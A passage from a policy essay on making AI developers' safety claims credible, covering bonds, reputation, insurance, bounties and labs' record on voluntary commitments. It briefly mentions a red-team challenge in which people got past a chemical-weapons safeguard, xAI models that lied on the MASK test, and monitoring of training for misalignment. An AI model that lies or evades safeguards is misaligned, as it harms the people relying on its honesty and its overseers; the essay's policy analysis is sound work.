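An inspector can tell whether a coal company has refilled a pit, but it is less clear who could rule that an AI developer's claim was false. If competent judges could disagree about the claim, *q* rises towards *p* and no bond works well. The developer should therefore stake its bond on the same checkable facts about its testing that an executive could swear to, rather than on a judgement that the model is safe. It should also name the judge in advance and give up any veto over the ruling.

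Ordinary courts would be slow to make the decision, and the law is unclear. The Trump administration has favoured holding developers liable for harm over writing new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents address who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful a developer has to be. A model's behaviour depends partly on the customer who deploys it, so the developer and the customer can blame each other. This uncertainty reduces the chance that a developer pays, which weakens the threat of liability however large the damages might be.

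### When a bad reputation is expensive

Companies often say that their reputation is at stake, which would make it a kind of bond that they post automatically. There is strong evidence that reputation works this way when companies lie to investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out.

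Some of that fall only corrected an inflated share price, and some reflected expected fines and settlements. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the fall to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and investors would offer worse terms in future. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from lost reputation.

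For pollution, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell significantly after companies broke environmental laws, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. Investors apparently expected the companies to pay their fines and carry on as before. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, but the fines were known for only 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either.

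The two kinds of offence differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that it matters who the victim is. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) provides better evidence because it studied companies punished by the same financial regulators in Britain. It found reputational losses nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct harmed customers or investors, but no such loss when it harmed third parties. This makes sense because cheated customers can take their business elsewhere, which people who breathe a factory's smoke can't do if they never bought anything from it.

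Catastrophic risk from AI looks more like pollution. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no dealings with the developer, and customers who liked the product might well keep using it. A disaster large enough to lead to criminal investigations or new laws would hurt the company badly, but mainly through government action. A false claim that an agent is safe to run on a customer's servers is closer to the accounting cases, because the customer suffers directly.

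If investors punished a $500 billion developer for lying as they punish companies for false accounts, the reputational part of its loss would be about $127 billion. With a 20% chance of exposure, the developer would expect to lose about $25 billion, far more than the $2 billion it could gain in the race example. The $127 billion estimate is probably too high for such a big company, since even the largest tenth of the misreporting firms had an average market value of only $16.3 billion. If investors instead treated the lie like pollution, the developer would lose little beyond the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

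A developer can make its reputation a better guarantee of its safety claims by repeating them where investors and customers rely on them. If Anthropic summarised a Risk Report's main factual claims in its shareholder filings, a lie about them would also be a lie to investors. Writing such claims into a customer's contract would likewise make a lie about them a lie to that customer.

### What insurers will cover

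Most existing AI insurance has little to do with frontier developers' attestations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so nobody has priced it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. A few specialists and start-ups sell explicit AI cover, on widely varying terms. One policy, which the start-up Armilla launched through Lloyd's of London in 2025, pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in the insurer's initial assessment.

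That policy comes fairly close to backing a claim about a model, because the insurer tests the product and loses money if its assessment was wrong. But it mostly covers mistakes made by unreliable chatbots. Some developers also promise to cover certain customers' legal costs in copyright disputes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes these promises as narrow, because developers won't accept open-ended liability for what customers do with their models.

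Insurers have good reasons to be nervous about AI. More than 80% of business deployments depend on models from three companies, so one fault could lead many customers to file claims at once. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones when the technology changes every few months. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on standards and data. Several of these authors work for insurers or an AI insurance company, so they have an interest in this market growing.

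Insurance also moves the loss away from the developer, which is the opposite of what a bond does. It helps outsiders mainly if the insurer inspects the developer, charges more for bad practices and makes the developer pay part of any loss. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, argues for compulsory insurance because it would give an outside party a financial stake in an accurate assessment. Car insurers fund independent crash tests for this reason.

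*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes. They couldn't use an insurer they owned, because the largest developers would then insure themselves. Self-insurance would be another form of the coal industry's mistake, so the proposal is right to rule it out. But if no insurer offers the cover, the requirement becomes a ban on development, which the proposal isn't meant to impose.

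### Making rivals pay for one another

One way around the shortage of insurers is a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) suggests one for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and share safety research. American nuclear operators already have a mutual, and they also share liability under the Price-Anderson Act. After a nuclear accident, ordinary insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, the whole industry pays up to about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest.

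A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would similarly make AI companies pay damages that a bankrupt rival couldn't. This is one of the few ideas that would directly address the pressure to race. If OpenAI might have to pay for Anthropic's accident, it has a reason to want Anthropic to say when its safeguards aren't ready, and to slow down.

Sharing losses also weakens each company's incentive to be careful. If five members split every loss equally, each pays only a fifth of the cost of its own carelessness. Members could agree on easy standards or keep one another's incidents quiet. A mutual would therefore need to charge careless members more, and an outsider would need to check how it decided who was careless.

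### Catastrophe bonds put investors' money at risk

Catastrophe bonds work differently from a coal company's bond. Investors put money into a separate fund and earn a high return. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes these bonds for AI. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

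Even that whole fund is smaller than the $1 billion minimum in the first example, and none of it belongs to the developers. They would risk only the annual payment, which would rise if an independent index rated their safety practices poorly. The price could still be informative. If investors refused to buy at any plausible price, outsiders would learn that people with money to lose either thought the risk was higher than developers had admitted or couldn't judge it.

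The bond also needs a clear trigger. Hurricane bonds can use wind speed, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that AI has no accepted equivalent. AI Frontiers suggests freezing the money when a specified technical failure occurs and paying it out after a court confirms who is liable. This would secure the money sooner than waiting for a court ruling, but somebody would still have to define the failure.

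### Pay that executives can lose

A bond paid by the company may not influence the executive who signs the attestation. Holding back part of that executive's pay would affect them more directly. British banks must defer part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and can cancel the unpaid part if misconduct comes to light. American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover excess executive bonuses after correcting their accounts. That rule should cover Anthropic's executives now that its shares are listed, but it applies only to errors in the company's accounts, not to errors in its Risk Reports. No frontier developer is known to hold back executives' pay as security for its safety claims.

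The amounts would have to be large. In the earlier example, the safety officer owned 1% of a $500 billion company, and refusing to approve a model cost the officer $100 million. If a false signature had a 20% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million for the expected loss to outweigh that $100 million. Losing a cash bonus of a few million dollars would be far too small a penalty, but $500 million is only a tenth of the officer's shares. The company could forbid the officer to sell that tenth for five years and cancel it if an independent panel found that the officer had knowingly signed a false statement.

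This wouldn't delay a launch or tie up any of the company's money, so it is one of the cheaper devices available. Its main drawback is that an executive who discovers a mistake after signing has a strong financial reason to hide it. The rules should therefore let someone who promptly reports an error keep most or all of the shares.

### Paying people to prove the company wrong

Some AI companies already pay outsiders to break their safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Four people got through all eight levels of the test, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The payout was a bounty for disproving a safety claim, although the claim was about a prototype and the sum was trivial for the company.

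In the bond calculation, a bounty helps mainly by raising *p*, the chance of exposing a lie. If better rewards raised *p* from 20% to 50%, the minimum bond in a race would fall from $10 billion to $4 billion. The developer could also promise the finder a share of the forfeited bond. Even 1% of $4 billion is $40 million, enough to keep a team of experts searching for a long time. A prize that large would also attract false accusations, so claimants might have to pay a deposit that they lose if their case is frivolous.

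Outsiders can try to win a bounty by breaking a safeguard, but they can't discover that a company left an embarrassing test out of its report. To expose such omissions, the bounty would have to be open to employees, with legal protection for those who claim it. A small bounty that nobody claims is also weak evidence of safety, because the people best able to win it may not think it's worth their time.

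| Device | Status in late 2026 | Who loses money if things go wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for businesses that use AI | On sale, with patchy cover and growing exclusions | The insurer, and the customer for anything excluded |
| Developers' promises to cover customers' copyright claims | In use, but narrow | The developer |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers | Proposed | The insurer, and the developer for any part it keeps |
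| A mutual or shared liability | Proposed for AI, in use for nuclear power | All the developers |
| AI catastrophe bonds | Proposed | Investors |
| Executive pay forfeited for false safety claims | Not known to exist at a frontier developer | The executive who signed |
| Bounties for breaking safeguards | In use, with small prizes | The developer |
| A bond behind a safety attestation | Not known to exist | The developer |

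A developer can post its own bond without a new law or a willing insurer. In the race example, a $10 billion bond would cost an honest company about $600 million in the first year, including the risk of losing it by mistake, and would earn it $2 billion in sales and trust. If the return were that good, a developer would probably have tried it. Perhaps customers pay far less than that for a safety claim they can believe, or developers don't trust anyone to judge such a claim. Less charitably, developers may not be sure enough of their own claims.

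A law could require every frontier developer to post a bond, so that careful companies aren't the only ones paying for one. But the requirement might shut out companies that can't raise the money, as Shavell warns about minimum asset rules in general. The largest developers might not object to that, so legislators should be somewhat wary if those developers ask for a very large bond.

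## How well AI companies have kept safety promises under competition

No AI developer is known to have put up a bond, but developers have made many public safety promises since 2023, some of them jointly and to governments. Enough of these promises should have been fulfilled by now to check whether companies kept them. Companies have mostly kept promises that required little of them or helped sell the product. They have done worse with promises that required computing power or delayed a launch, though there were some exceptions in 2026.

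### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

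The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the early signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done without promising anything.

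| Promise | Result across the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the models can do | All 16 passed |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | Average of 92%, though companies that make neither passed automatically |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34%, and eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | Two passed, OpenAI and Anthropic |
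| Help citizens understand the technology | None passed |

Every company reported what its models can do, which is unsurprising because these reports also advertise the models. But protecting model weights from theft is expensive and wins few customers.

But the study measures public disclosure rather than private conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may protect its model weights well but have good reason not to explain how. Some signers hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The scoring can also be generous; for example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

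The low scores still matter to an outsider deciding whether to believe a company, because a precaution that outsiders can't see gives them no reassurance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each would publish the thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The details were due before a summit in France in February 2025.

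The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by the deadline. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The grades are a matter of opinion, but it's easy to check whether a company has published a framework. By the following December, there were 20 signatories, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 published policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, although the companies had promised both.

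Publishing a framework is also easier than writing a strong one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have promised far more than they did, even if the standard is harsh for such a young industry. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, though Anthropic has since made that promise to METR.

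Some promises also became weaker. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August, it said instead that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but later removed the number. Neither company clearly justified its changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause.

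### Three promises that came due

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team would work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it anything close to 20%.

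A breach of OpenAI's promise would have been hard to prove, because the wording let the company deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year and OpenAI never published a running total. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not a fifth of its rapidly growing supply.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports safety results. It called the release experimental and published the card about three weeks later, when the model was already available to anyone. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. Google may well have run the safety tests before launch, but people deciding whether to use the model at launch couldn't see the results in a model card.

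Google had a similar problem in February 2026. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes an update to a mode of Gemini 3 that raised its score on a reasoning test to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new safety evaluations, Google pointed to those for the older model, then added that it had done more tests before the launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that the update had already been running on the new model.

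The third company, xAI, met the Seoul deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished version and published one in August. The finished framework had an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

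xAI's conduct looks the worst of the three, but outsiders caught it only because the company had published a number. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows what happens with vaguer rules. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, which its critics thought should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No outside body could settle the question before the launch.

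None of these companies is known to have blamed its rivals, so competition is only a plausible explanation. In early 2025, however, Google cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it withdrew a separate promise, made in 2018, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance (Wildeford, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*).

### Clauses that depend on rivals

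Some companies' frameworks take competitors into account, so the companies can relax a safeguard without breaking a promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this only if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond that from competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

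The rationale is the same marginal risk argument that Anthropic's policy allows. If a rival already sells a model that will help design a pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to help may drive away legitimate biologists while barely slowing a terrorist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

This is a good argument for any single decision, but it can lead to bad results when applied to many. Suppose several companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a release that raises the risk of a catastrophe by no more than a tenth of its current level. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times what it was. As Stelling and colleagues put it, if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too.

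OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival keeps its safeguards from falling below the worst company's. But if every other company stays only slightly more protective than the worst one, the worst company effectively sets the industry's standard, and it no longer looks much worse than the rest.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A less conspicuous provision may be more worrying. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can therefore allow for a rival's weak safeguards without invoking the "may adjust" clause, and so without announcing that it has done so.

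In an attestation, "acceptable risk" could mean that the risk is low or that it's no higher than competitors' risks. A company could remove the ambiguity by publishing a separate judgement on each. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests going further by translating companies' different wordings into common minimum standards that an auditor could check. But it concludes that the evidence needed to set a defensible minimum for biological risks doesn't exist yet.

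### Why rivals may ignore a warning

If a developer tells its competitors it has found evidence that the next generation of models will be dangerous, they have reason to be suspicious, because the developer would gain if they slowed down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets the level of risk at which it would act too high, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. It also finds that a lab that discloses evidence selectively, to make the danger look worse, can destroy trust in all the evidence the labs share.

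Suspicion can greatly weaken a safety warning, as a hypothetical example shows. A rival thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger, and that an honest lab would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A warning then raises the rival's estimate to 50%. But if the rival thinks the lab would exaggerate and warn 60% of the time when there was no danger, the same warning raises the estimate only to 14%. A rival that would slow down only if its estimate reached 40% would then carry on, even if the warning was honest.

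According to the model, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack fits this fairly well. It embarrassed OpenAI, so it was hard to mistake for a sales tactic, and other companies could search their own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own before the end of July. Anthropic's evidence that AI is speeding up its research is much harder to check, because the company removed most of the details from METR's published assessment to avoid helping competitors, the people it most needs to convince.

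AI developers may not slow down even after a warning that everyone believes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. After a limited disaster, the developers think a catastrophe is more likely, but they keep racing because coming second is still worth almost nothing. A developer that rates its own chances above its rival's may speed up. In this model, a disaster slows the race only if it changes what the developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them pay for the harm they cause.

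OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack is partly a counterexample, because it slowed down before any new law required it to. But the attack also brought bad publicity and attention from regulators, which changed what the company stood to lose. OpenAI also restarted its large training run within about six weeks of disclosing the attack.

### Restraint that cost something

AI companies have sometimes put safety first despite competition. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse in weapons development, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. That summer, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it in August.

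AI companies gave up more for safety in 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and suspended general releases of new advanced models in November. OpenAI delayed Astra and then dropped its planned successor. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for its most capable models, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. The superalignment pledge was also for 20%, but this figure applies only to the work being monitored. This time, product teams can't easily take the computing power back, because OpenAI has made the monitoring a condition of the training.

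These decisions are good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up money or time while its rivals are close. But companies tend to announce their sacrifices and keep quiet about the shortcuts they take, so the public record probably makes them look better than they are.

Few of these acts fulfilled an earlier promise, and a company's published commitments have been a rather poor guide to when it would hold back. OpenAI's framework called for the Astra slowdown, but no published rule is known to have required Anthropic's suspension or OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra. The superalignment pledge, among the most definite promises of its kind, failed within a year.

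### Slowing down together

Many people inside these companies now say restraint by one company isn't enough. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call.

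In the second part of the essay, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would let the government block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

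*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to prefer a common rule to restraint by a single lab. In its model, a developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates by hurrying. Three competing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months. A common rule limiting how much they devote to research would stretch that to 69 months, while one lab's restraint would extend it much less. The figures are illustrative and depend on the model's assumptions, but it's hard to see how one careful company could slow a race by itself if the others still gain as much from speeding up.

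A common rule that made rivals wait too should also remove most of the cost that competition adds to a delay. In the first section's example, a close rival raised a safe developer's cost of waiting from 40 to 120, which was more than it gained from being believed. But once the law makes everyone wait, waiting no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, just as signatures stopped distinguishing companies once every chief executive had to certify the accounts. Outsiders would then learn only from what testers found during the delay.

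David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that leading companies want rules they can easily afford and newcomers can't. It is worth taking seriously because the costs of complying with Sarbanes–Oxley fell most heavily on small companies, and Anthropic would presumably find it easier than a start-up to host a team of evaluators. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would constrain the companies with the strongest models first. The employees' letter is less open to the charge than Amodei's essays, though many signatories probably own shares in a leading developer.

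The early-warning model would also predict Sacks's reaction. Amodei's warning could be both true and good for Anthropic's business, and people who can't check the evidence will tend to notice the business benefit. Anthropic could weaken the objection by supporting exemptions for small developers and by showing more of its evidence to people who don't trust the company.

Gallagher argues that auditing achieves little if companies write the rules they are audited against. Gallagher also notes that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework for California's SB 53 just before the law took effect, and that OpenAI later published one too. In American accounting, an independent nonprofit board writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. A similar body for AI would need experts who understand frontier models, and a large share of them work for the companies it would regulate.
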